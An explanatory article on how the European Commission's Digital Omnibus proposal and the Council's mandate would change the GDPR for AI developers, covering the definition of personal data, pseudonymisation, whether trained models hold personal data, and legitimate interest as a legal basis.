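# GDPR amendments in the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package

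## The proposal and the data protection law it would change

The Digital Omnibus is a proposed European Union regulation that would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It would also amend the EU's rules on cookies, cyber incident reporting and data sharing. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published the proposal on 19 November 2025 as COM(2025) 837. An "omnibus" is a single bill that changes many laws at once.

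The proposal is not yet law. Member state governments, acting through the Council of the EU, agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own, which it should do in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, and any line can still change until they agree on one, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). In the meantime, the GDPR applies as before.

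Much of the proposal makes routine changes. A few articles matter to people who build AI. They cover when data count as personal, when a company may train AI on personal data without asking for consent, and what it must do about sensitive data that are included unintentionally. All of these articles rely on the GDPR's terms.

### The GDPR as one AI developer meets it

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly, whereas a directive works through the national laws that each country passes to carry it out. The GDPR would cover a company in Lyon that trains a language model (a program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text) and sells access to it as a chatbot. A company in California that offered the same chatbot to people in France would face the same rules.

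The company's first problem is that its training text contains a lot of personal data. *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), by the law firm William Fry, prints the current definition beside the proposed wording. Personal data is currently any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, called the data subject, who might be identified, for example, by a name, an identification number, a location or an online identifier. A forum post under someone's full name is personal data, and so is a post under a nickname, at least for the forum operator who holds the matching email address. Posts that anyone can read are also covered, because the GDPR has no general exemption for public information. False information can be personal data too. If the chatbot generates a false claim that a named baker in Lille went bankrupt, that claim is the baker's personal data.

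If the company replaces the names in a dataset with codes and keeps the key in a separate file, the data are pseudonymised. The GDPR still applies to the company because it has the key. The law would stop applying only if the data were anonymous, meaning that nobody could identify a person from them by any means they are reasonably likely to use. All other data about people are personal data, and almost anything the company does with them (collecting, storing, filtering, training, deleting) counts as processing.

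Responsibility for processing depends on who makes the decisions. Our company decides to collect web text and what to do with it, so it is the controller and has nearly all the duties. The cloud provider whose machines it rents is a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf under a contract that the GDPR prescribes. The same firm can hold both roles. When a bank uses the chatbot to answer its customers' emails, the bank is the controller and the company in Lyon is its processor. If the company then decides to keep those emails to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use.

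A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data, and Article 6 offers six:

- the data subject's consent
- a contract with the data subject that requires the processing
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the protection of someone's life
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
- a legitimate interest of the controller or of someone else, unless the interests or rights of the data subject outweigh it

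Most of these legal bases don't apply to web text. The company can't get consent from everyone who wrote or appeared on the pages because it has no way to reach most of them, and it has no contract with them. No law requires it to train a chatbot, nobody's life depends on the training, and the company isn't a public authority. That leaves legitimate interest. Cornelißen notes that developers often rely on it already, though the legal footing has been in dispute. Article 88c, the Commission's proposed new article on AI, therefore deals with this one basis.

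Even with a legal basis, the company must follow the GDPR principles that govern all processing. Under purpose limitation, it must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. If it stored a customer's conversation to answer her, it has to decide whether training a new model on that conversation is close enough to the original purpose. It must consider the link between the two uses, the setting in which she typed the conversation, how sensitive the content is and what could happen to her as a result. Data minimisation means using only the data the purpose requires. This is hard to reconcile with model training, because developers have generally found that more text makes a better model. In practice, the principle encourages them to choose sources carefully and remove details such as phone numbers before training.

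Article 9 prohibits the processing of special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories are: data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. There are currently ten exceptions, including explicit consent and data that the person has clearly made public herself. This is the hardest part of the law for the company in Lyon, because a program that copies web pages by the million can't tell who made the data public. The exception may cover a woman's post about her own cancer on an open blog, but it doesn't cover her brother's post about it. Even when an Article 9 exception applies, the company also needs a legal basis under Article 6.

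Data subjects can ask the controller what it does with their data and get a copy, have errors corrected, have data erased or its use restricted, take some of the data elsewhere, and object to processing based on legitimate interest. Article 22 also protects them against decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a machine makes alone. The controller normally has a month to respond to a request. It can easily erase a web page from a stored dataset, but erasing it from a trained model is harder because training spreads whatever the model takes from the page across billions of numerical settings, so there is no separate entry for a person that an engineer could delete.

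Each member state has an independent regulator, such as the CNIL in France. When a company operates in several countries, the regulator in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. Regulators can demand documents, order a company to stop processing, and fine it. For breaches of the principles, the legal bases or individual rights, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €80 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is still €20 million, twice its turnover. Breaches of more administrative duties, such as reporting a data leak, carry half those maximums.

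### Where personal data enter AI work

Web scraping is the largest source of data for a company like this one. Its software copies pages in bulk, including CVs, obituaries, court reports and arguments in the comments under newspaper articles. The people in them usually have no dealings with the company and don't know it exists. The company can't write to each of them, so it relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis and on general notices that few of them will see.

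Licensed data may name people directly, as a newspaper's archive does, or replace their names with codes. A hospital group, for example, might offer discharge letters with codes in place of the patients' names and keep the key. For the hospital, those letters are clearly personal data. One of the main disputes over the Digital Omnibus is whether they are also personal data for a buyer who has no realistic way of identifying the patients. Cornelißen advises anyone buying pseudonymised training data to watch the Council's wording on this point.

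Once the chatbot is on sale, users talk to it about things like their marriages, managers and test results. At this stage the company knows who its users are and can inform them properly or ask for their consent. But users also enter information about other people, who have not agreed to this.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, often uses a customer's own records. An insurer might supply ten thousand old claim files so that the model learns to summarise them. The insurer collected those files to settle claims, so purpose limitation is an issue here too. They also contain a lot of health data.

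Personal data also pass through the finished system in prompts and answers. The data in an answer may come from the user or from a passage of training text that the model reproduces. If a lender uses the system to decide on loan applications without human involvement, Article 22 applies.

The Commission's proposed Article 88c, as William Fry reproduces it, covers processing "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model, so it applies to daily use as well as training. The proposed rule on special categories covers sensitive data that a controller finds in its training, testing or validation sets or in the model itself. So the drafters accepted that a trained model can contain personal data, though some developers resist that view.

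### Two proposals of 19 November 2025

The Commission tabled two omnibus proposals on the same day. One, COM(2025) 836, called the AI Omnibus here, amends the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on the safety of AI systems. It moved quickly, and the member states' representatives confirmed a compromise with Parliament on 13 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Cornelißen reports that the postponed AI Act deadlines have been in force since July.

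The Digital Omnibus is the slower and much broader of the two. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists seven laws to amend and four to repeal in its title, and its Articles 7 and 8 amend two more. Its contents fall under four broad headings.

The proposal would amend the GDPR and Regulation 2018/1725, the equivalent law for the EU's own institutions. It would also move the rules for personal data on people's phones and computers, including data in cookies, from the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on confidential communications, to the GDPR. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would build a single portal where companies could file the cyber incident reports they must now make under several laws, including the GDPR, the NIS 2 Directive on network security and DORA, the regulation on the digital resilience of financial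 firms.

On data sharing, it would fold three laws into the Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data from connected products and on switching between cloud providers:

- the Data Governance Act
- the Open Data Directive
- the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, of which only the ban on forcing companies to keep data in one country would survive

The fourth law the proposal would repeal, a 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat their business users, has little to do with data. The Commission considers that newer platform laws have superseded it, though a few of its provisions would stay in force until the end of 2032. If the proposal passed, the Data Act and the GDPR would remain as the two main laws on data, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The same summary cites an initial estimate of at least €5 billion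 in savings by 2029.

The Commission calls the amendments technical and maintains that they preserve the existing standard of protection. In the memorandum attached to the proposal, it reports that stakeholders generally find the GDPR balanced and sound, and that complaints came especially from smaller companies and associations with few, often low-risk uses of data. Those complaints support shorter privacy notices for a sports club, but they are a much weaker reason for a new article on training AI models, which is seldom a small or low-risk use. For that article, the Commission argues instead that data are a fundamental resource for the EU economy and that the amendments should unlock their use, especially for AI. Unlocking data is a separate aim from simplifying the law, and an amendment may serve only one of them.

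### The GDPR articles that would change

Article 3 of the proposal contains all the GDPR amendments. Only the changes to Article 9 and the new Article 88c explicitly mention AI systems and models, but several others would affect AI developers just as much, especially the change to the definition of personal data. The table is based on the Commission proposal.

| GDPR article | What the Commission proposal would change |
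|---|---|
| 4 (definitions) | Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use; new definitions, including one of "scientific research" |
| 5 (principles) | Reuse for archiving, research or statistics would count as compatible with the original purpose, without the usual compatibility test |
| 9 (special categories) | Two new exceptions: one, with conditions, for developing and operating AI, and one for biometric identity checks under the person's sole control |
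| 12 (handling of requests) | Controllers could refuse, or charge for, access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection |
| 13 (information to data subjects) | Fewer notices in simple, low-risk relationships and in some research |
| 22 (automated decisions) | A list of permitted cases would replace the present wording; a contract could justify a fully automated decision even where a human could have taken it |
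| 33 (breach notification) | Controllers would report to the regulator only breaches likely to cause a high risk, within 96 hours instead of 72 |
| 35 (impact assessments) | EU-wide lists of when an assessment is necessary, with a common template, in place of national lists |
| 41a (new) | The Commission could set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain organisations |
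| 57, 64 and 70 (tasks of the regulators) | Adjustments that follow from the changes to Articles 33 and 35 |
| 88a (new) | Consent rules for cookies and similar access to a person's device, with a list of exemptions |
| 88b (new) | Websites would have to respect consent choices that a browser or other software sends automatically |
| 88c (new) | Legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for developing and operating AI, with safeguards and an unconditional right to object |

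Some of these changes would take effect well after the regulation itself. For instance, the new breach rules would start 18 months after it enters into force, and browser makers would have four years to build in the consent signals.

### Three texts and one opinion

Three documents now set out competing versions of these amendments, and they don't carry equal weight.

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 formally starts the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council have equal say. The proposal has no legal force until both have adopted the same text.

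The Council mandate of 21 October 2026 is the position that the governments' negotiators will take into those talks. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it, and the full text is document 14756/26. The governments settled on it after months of argument, and it differs enough from the Commission proposal that some rows of the table above seem out of date. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), reports that the governments kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and preferred national reporting portals to a single EU one. The cookie rules would stay in the ePrivacy Directive. The article on AI remains as Article 88bis, and Cornelißen finds that an Article 25a on pseudonymisation restores part of what the Commission wanted from the new definition.

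The Parliament draft report dates from June 2026 and has the weakest standing of the three. It is the work of Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees, which are jointly responsible for the file, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Neither committee has voted on it. Other members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, and any of them could replace the draft's wording. The draft is therefore better evidence of where negotiations inside Parliament began than of the position Parliament will adopt. Once Parliament has a position, its negotiators will meet those of the Council and the Commission in a trilogue, the closed talks in which the EU settles most of its legislation.

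The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Neither has a vote on the proposal, but the Commission formally consulted both on 25 November 2025, and they adopted Joint Opinion 2/2026 on 10 February 2026. They had already given a separate opinion on the AI Omnibus in January. According to the EDPB's announcement, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), they assessed whether the proposal simplifies matters and makes the law more certain, and how it affects fundamental rights. They welcomed some of the GDPR changes, wanted others reworked, and urged the legislators to reject the new definition of personal data outright.

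Neither Parliament nor the Council has to follow the opinion. It still matters to a company like the one in Lyon, because the authorities on the Board would investigate and fine it, and their reading of a clause is a fair guide to how they would enforce it. Governments were already resisting the new definition in February, White notes, and the opinion supported their case. But it came four months before the Parliament draft report and eight before the Council mandate, so the regulators examined only the Commission's wording.

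## When training data count as personal data

The regulators objected most strongly to the new definition of personal data, which is also the amendment with the broadest effect on AI developers. A developer whose dataset isn't personal data needs no legal basis to train on it and doesn't have to give anyone a copy of their data, correct it or erase it. The developer also doesn't need Article 88c, which only helps companies to which the GDPR applies.

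Scraped web text would mostly stay personal data under any version of the proposal, because it is full of names that anyone can look up. The dispute is about data that are coded before being shared, such as medical records, card payments or mobile phone movements. Suppose a hospital replaces the names on 20,000 head scans with random codes and keeps the list that links codes to patients. It sends the scans to an AI developer, which trains a model to find tumours and later passes the scans to a health insurer. Each scan carries a date and the hospital's name. The developer would struggle to identify patients from those details, but the insurer could identify many of them by matching the details to its claims records.

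### The present test

Article 4(1) covers people who are identifiable "directly or indirectly", but does not specify who must be able to identify them. Recital 26, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles, gives guidance on this. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but recitals create no duties of their own. Recital 26 counts all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person to identify someone, including singling them out from a group, and takes into account cost, time and the available technology. It also treats pseudonymised data as information about an identifiable person if someone could attribute the data to that person using additional information.

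Lawyers have read this in two ways. On an absolute reading, the scans are personal data for everybody as long as the hospital has its list. On a relative reading, it depends on who holds them, so the scans might be personal data for the hospital and the insurer but not for the developer.

The EU Court of Justice leaned towards the relative reading in *Breyer*, a 2016 case about German government websites that stored visitors' IP addresses. Only a visitor's internet provider could connect an address to a name. The Court still treated the addresses as personal data for the websites' operator if German law gave the operator a way to have the authorities obtain the name, for instance after a cyberattack. Another party's knowledge therefore counts only if the data holder can realistically obtain it, which excludes methods that are illegal or take disproportionate effort.

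The developer probably can't obtain the hospital's list, since medical confidentiality stops the hospital from handing it over. But a head scan can itself identify a patient, because it captures the face. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reconstructed the faces of 84 volunteers from their scans and used software to match them with photographs. The software's first choice was correct for 70 of them. Removing the names is clearly not enough here, and a developer that wanted to rely on the relative reading would be wise to insist that the hospital remove the faces too.

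Data protection authorities have tended to be stricter than the relative reading suggests. Their 2014 opinion on anonymisation, issued by the EDPB's predecessor, asks whether anyone can still single out a person in the data, link two records about the same person, or infer something about that person. Under the EDPB's draft Guidelines 01/2025 on pseudonymisation, published for consultation in January 2025, coded data remain personal even when different parties hold the data and the key, if someone could combine them by means reasonably likely to be used. The draft also asks controllers to define a "pseudonymisation domain", the people and organisations that must not be able to attribute the data to specific individuals, and to consider what else they might know.

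### EDPS v SRB

Eight months later the Court ruled on coded data directly, in a case that the EDPS itself had brought to it.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the resolution of the Spanish lender Banco Popular in June 2017, it had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025). The SRB collected comments from them and replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to the names, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. It sent some of the coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

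The EDPS sided with the complainants. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled that decision in April 2023, and the Court of Justice set aside the annulment on 4 September 2025. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the ruling also guides interpretation of the GDPR because the two laws define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains.

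The SRB lost on two points, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). First, the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed those people's personal opinions. Second, a controller must judge its duty to name recipients from its own position when it collects the data. The SRB had the key, so the comments were personal data for it, and it had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters.

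On the larger question, though, the Court rejected the absolute reading. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, whether coded data are personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the company that receives them can reasonably identify anyone. A case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, treats the ruling as explicit confirmation of the relative approach.

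However, the Court added that data that are impersonal in one company's hands may become personal when the company makes them available to a recipient with the means to identify people. This appears in paragraphs 84 and 85 of the judgment, according to Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The idea goes back to *Scania*, a 2023 case in which the Court held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for a repairer who can connect it to an owner and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies it.

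Under current law, the hospital is sending personal data. It needs a legal basis and an exception for health data, and it has to tell patients about the developer. Privacy World argues that a purely theoretical risk of re-identification should count in favour of the disclosure, especially where the sender relies on legitimate interest. The GDPR doesn't apply to the developer if it really can't identify the patients, but it does apply to the insurer, which can. By analogy with *Scania*, the developer is probably processing personal data when it passes the scans to the insurer, but *EDPS v SRB* dealt with the original controller's transfer to Deloitte, not any onward transfer by Deloitte.

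### The Commission's rewording

The Commission proposal would add three sentences to Article 4(1), which Privacy World reprints in full.

Under the opening sentence, information would not be personal data for everyone merely because one organisation can identify the person it relates to. This is close to what the Court held. Whether the data are personal for the developer would no longer depend on the hospital's list.

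Under the next sentence of the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person using means "reasonably likely to be used by that entity". Recital 26, by contrast, also counts the means of "another person". How much this would change depends on whether a company's own means include what it could learn from others, as they did in *Breyer*. If a data broker sells lists of hospital appointments, the developer arguably already has the means to identify patients because it could buy a list, but it could argue that it has no such means until it buys one. The proposed wording doesn't settle this, so it would be unclear whether a good deal of commercial data is personal.

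Under the final sentence, data would not become personal for their present holder merely because "a potential subsequent recipient" has the means to identify someone. A practical argument for this is that almost any detailed record is identifiable to somebody, so a developer that had to consider every possible future recipient could seldom be sure that it was outside the GDPR. Such a requirement would come close to restoring the absolute reading.

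The Commission's text would not change the hospital's own position. The developer would be outside the GDPR while it trained its model, and it could argue that it was still outside when it sent the scans to the insurer, even if it knew the insurer could identify the patients. The insurer would then have personal data and would need a legal basis and an exception for health data. The patients' protection at this last step would therefore depend on the company that stands to gain most from identifying them. A careful hospital would prohibit onward transfers in its contract with the developer, but a breach of that contract would be a matter between the two of them, and the patients' data protection authority would have much less power to act on it.

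Member state governments saw similar problems when they first discussed the proposal. Their questions, as summarised by the Council of the EU, covered data brokers and online advertising, transfers to countries outside the EU, the difficulty of tracing pseudonymised datasets, and changes in identification technology. Those changes are a problem for anyone who keeps training data for years. A company that couldn't identify a patient in 2026 might do so easily with the software of 2030, and under a test based on the company's own means, the same unchanged files would then become personal data. The relative approach already has this consequence, but more companies would face it if more of them relied on their data falling outside the GDPR.

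### Article 41a

A test that depends on each company's abilities is hard to apply, so the Commission proposed Article 41a to make it more predictable. Under the article, the Commission could adopt implementing acts specifying when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain organisations. Implementing acts are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under an existing law, overseen by a committee of national experts but without a vote in Parliament. The Commission would review the available techniques and draw up criteria for assessing the risk that typical recipients could re-identify people. A company could use its compliance with these criteria as one element in showing that its data could not be used to re-identify anyone.

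Such an act might be more useful to the developer than the new definition. It could provide, for example, that head scans without faces or exact dates are not personal data for a company that has no patient records and has promised not to seek any. The developer could then rely on a rule instead of its lawyers' opinion.

The regulators argued that the Commission should not decide by implementing act what is no longer personal data, because that decision directly affects the scope of data protection law, according to the EDPB's announcement of the joint opinion. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* adds that the EDPB and EDPS consider consistent application in this area to be their own job and prefer guidelines by the EDPB. They have an institutional interest in that position, but EU law generally reserves the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and it is hard to think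 of anything more essential to the GDPR than which data it covers. One government also pointed out that Guidelines 01/2025 already existed, according to the same Council of the EU summary.

### Does the new wording follow the Court?

The EDPB and the EDPS argue that the new definition would significantly narrow the concept of personal data, and that it goes beyond the case law and "far beyond a targeted or technical amendment".

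The regulators think that the Commission took its wording from part of a single judgment and passed over earlier rulings that read identifiability broadly. Privacy World is unpersuaded. It notes that the Court refused in *EDPS v SRB* to treat pseudonymised data as personal "in all cases and for every person", and it finds the same organisation-by-organisation approach in *Breyer*, *Scania* and three other judgments. The law firm has the stronger argument here, because the Commission's opening sentence does little more than restate a holding.

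The regulators have a stronger argument about later recipients. They cite the Court's qualification that impersonal data may become personal when someone makes them available to a recipient able to identify people, and they note that the Court did not limit this to a particular kind of transfer. The Commission's final sentence suggests the opposite. One might be able to reconcile the two by stressing the word "potential", so that a recipient who might exist someday would not make the data personal, but an existing insurer with claims records would. But a developer's lawyers are unlikely to offer that interpretation, and the Commission could have written it into the text. Privacy World concedes that the sentence may create uncertainty and could harm the right to data protection, but regards this as a drafting fault that doesn't justify dropping the whole amendment.

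The new definition could also conflict with the EU's constitutional rules. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the regulators tied the definition to Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Both protect personal data, and a regulation can't amend either. If the new definition were narrower than the concept in the Charter, an amendment meant to create certainty could lead to several years of litigation. The Court could interpret the definition broadly or strike it down, and companies that had relied on it in the meantime would have trained on personal data without a legal basis.

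Finally, the proposed wording depends on whether an organisation can "identify" someone, but a company can affect people without knowing who they are. An advertiser may track a phone by its serial number for two years, learn that its owner is pregnant and in debt, and choose what to show her accordingly. Privacy World supports the reform but says the regulators have a point here, and suggests including "singling out" from recital 26 in any new definition. The same gap could matter for a chatbot company that trains on conversations grouped by a permanent user code, because it can compile a detailed picture of one person without knowing their name.

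Pseudonymised data would remain personal for whoever held the key, so Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, overstated the effect of the redefinition when it said that such data would lose the GDPR's protection. The Bundesrat also warned of legal gaps and asked for objective criteria for when identification is sufficiently probable. The request for criteria seems more useful, because much of the uncertainty comes from the phrase "reasonably likely", which the Commission's wording would keep.

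### The Council's Article 25a

EU governments' first compromise deleted both the new definition and Article 41a, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed the deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The relative approach then returned in stages. The Council of the EU's February draft had a recital about guidelines to help controllers show that pseudonymised data do not lead to re-identification. In March, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (Council of the EU, 2026), a paper of German comments, included a recital under which information is not personal data for an organisation without the means to identify the person. By April the negotiators had a draft Article 29a. According to an explanatory note from the Council, it would have moved parts of recitals 26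 and 28 into the binding text and required the EDPB to issue an opinion with criteria for pseudonymisation and anonymisation. A compromise of 3 September went further, stating explicitly that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*).

The Council mandate of 21 October puts the rule in Article 25a, and Cornelißen describes its main parts. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person behind them. If the third party passed the data to someone who could identify the person, the transfer would again count as processing personal data. A processor would always remain subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would have to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

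*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) calls this a relative definition of personal data backed by a new article. That description fits the effect on a company that buys coded data, but the wording of Article 4(1) would not change.

Our developer could train on the scans outside the GDPR, just as under the Commission's text. The difference comes when it shares them. Sending the scans to the insurer would be processing personal data, so the developer would need a legal basis and an exception for health data, and a regulator could fine it for having neither. Sending them to a university laboratory with no way of identifying patients would remain outside the GDPR. The developer would therefore have to find out whether each recipient could identify patients before sharing the scans. Putting them on a public website, as AI researchers often do with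 datasets, would be especially risky, because someone who downloads them might well have matching records.

This is close to the Court's qualification, and it fixes the weakest part of the Commission's wording. But the result is slightly odd for the developer, which has no GDPR duties while it holds the data and takes on all of them when it sends the data to a company that can identify the people concerned. It will be unable to comply unless it has recorded where the scans came from and what they contain. A cautious developer would keep such records from the start, even though the GDPR would not yet require them.

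The rule on processors covers companies that handle data on someone else's instructions, such as one hired to store or label a hospital's scans. Without the rule, the company could claim that the scans weren't personal data in its hands, even though the hospital can identify every patient. It could then ignore the security and confidentiality terms that the GDPR requires in its contract. Whether the GDPR covered an AI developer would depend largely on its arrangement with the hospital. If it trained a tumour detector for the hospital, on the hospital's instructions, it would be a processor and would stay under the GDPR. If it trained the same detector on the same scans as its own product, it could be outside it. A developer would therefore have fewer duties when pursuing its own commercial purposes than when working for the hospital, and hospitals would need to watch for developers that restructured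 their contracts to take advantage of this.

Critics on the other side thought the Council was giving regulators too much power. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued in June that the Council was cutting back the statute, expanding the recitals and giving more interpretive power to the authorities whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The October text partly addresses this objection by putting the relative rule in an article. But the EDPB would still write the practical guidance. Whatever the governments intended, if the EDPB asked for very strong proof that a recipient can't identify anyone, few companies would benefit from Article 25a.

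*Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026), which summarises the Parliament draft report, emphasises data intermediation, oversight of the Data Act, cybersecurity, and GDPR safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions. If Parliament left Article 4(1) alone and added nothing on pseudonymisation, *EDPS v SRB* would continue to apply to the hospital, the developer and the insurer. The developer would fall outside the GDPR if it could not identify the patients, and the transfer to the insurer would probably fall within it. The Council's text would then differ from Parliament's mainly in making the rule explicit. If Parliament instead adopted the Commission's sentence on later recipients, Parliament and the Council would have a substantive disagreement to settle in the trilogue.

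### Whether a trained model contains personal data

The developer may delete the scans after training and keep only the model. Whether the GDPR still applies then depends on whether the model itself contains personal data, and regulators have disagreed about this. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data because it holds only numerical relationships between fragments of words.

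The EDPB took a more cautious view that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested and which also covers legitimate interest. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data may be anonymous, but that regulators have to check each case. For a model to qualify, it must be very unlikely ("insignificant" in the Board's word) that anyone could either extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. A model built to produce information about particular people, such as one that imitates a named individual's voice, would not qualify as anonymous.

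The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with documents. Regulators may look at how it chose and cleaned its sources, whether it used training methods that limit what a model retains about any single record, and how well the model resisted known attacks. The claim also depends on how people can access the model. A company can put filters on a chatbot it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without those filters.

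Experiments show that extraction can be a practical possibility. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested models whose settings anyone can download. They cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model handles one at a time. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of 50 smaller ones, one for each token:

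P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

One measure counted a passage as memorised if P was above one half. That is a demanding standard, because the model has to give the right token a probability of about 98.6% on average over fifty consecutive tokens.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, met this standard for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. A Meta model of similar size from 2023 met it for about 4%. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was only 0.13%, and the researchers found that the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested. A model may hold long stretches of one text nearly word for word and almost nothing of another, so general statements about what models store are unreliable.

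These were novels, not personal records, and the web is full of quotations from Harry Potter. By the same logic, a model should retain more about a footballer than about someone with a single forum post, but obscurity may not protect that person. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 were copies of training text. Of those, 46 named individuals outside news reports and 32 contained contact details such as addresses or telephone numbers. The study shows that a model can store such details, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the results don't establish how often today's models do this.

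The Board gave no figure for "insignificant", and the choice matters. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of completing a passage with somebody's address, an attacker needs about a thousand attempts on average, which a computer can make quickly and for little money. The attacker also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which may be harder. A language model with published settings that reproduced private addresses at such a rate would have difficulty passing the Board's test. The hospital's tumour detector, by contrast, takes in a scan and returns a score, so nobody can simply ask it for a patient's picture. An attacker who already had someone's scan might still infer from the model's unusual confidence that the scan was in the training set, and so learn that the person had been a patient at that hospital.

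The Commission's definition could change whether a model counts as personal data for companies that use one someone else has built. A bank that rents a chatbot might argue that the model is not personal data for the bank because the bank has no means of extracting anyone's data from it, even if a specialist could extract some. The Board's test takes the specialist's ability into account. The bank could not easily rely on Article 25a, which, as Cornelißen describes it, deals with pseudonymised data, because a model isn't simply a coded copy of its training set. The guidance on anonymisation that the Council wants from the EDPB would be a more natural place to set out how small the risk of extraction has to be and how a developer should measure it.

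## Legitimate interest as the legal basis for AI development

A developer that can't show its training data is anonymous needs a legal basis for using it, and for scraped text that basis is legitimate interest. The Commission's proposal would add an article to the GDPR on legitimate interest and AI. Some lawyers think the article merely confirms what developers may already do, while its fiercest critics think it would settle the matter in the developers' favour in advance. Assessing these views requires knowing the current law, which regulators and courts have applied to AI several times since 2024.

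### The three-step test

The EDPB completed its general guidance on legitimate interest, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026, about three weeks after governments agreed the Council mandate. Under the guidelines, a controller can rely on this basis only if it pursues a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not take precedence. It should record its reasoning before it starts processing the data. The Board does not regard legitimate interest as a last resort, but it warns companies against choosing it because it looks less demanding than the alternatives.

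Almost any lawful business aim qualifies as a legitimate interest. The company must state the interest clearly, and it must already exist, so a vague plan to find some use for the data later wouldn't count. In *KNLTB*, a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. A company that trains a chatbot to sell should therefore easily meet this requirement.

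The necessity test is stricter, because a company can't use this legal basis if it could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a less intrusive way. In the tennis case, the Court noted that the association could have told its members about the plan and asked whether they agreed. That reasoning is a bigger problem for a company that can contact its users directly than for one that scrapes pages written by strangers.

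Most disputes are about the balancing. The outcome depends on how sensitive the data are, what people could reasonably expect, how the processing could affect them, and what the company has done to limit the harm. Recital 47 of the GDPR ties those expectations to the time and context in which the company collected the data. A company's interest can be lawful and commercially vital and still be outweighed by people's rights. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect the company to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though advertising pays for the service.

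The balancing test doesn't produce a numerical result, so two conscientious regulators could assess the same dataset and disagree. A company may find out which of them was right only after it has paid to train its model.

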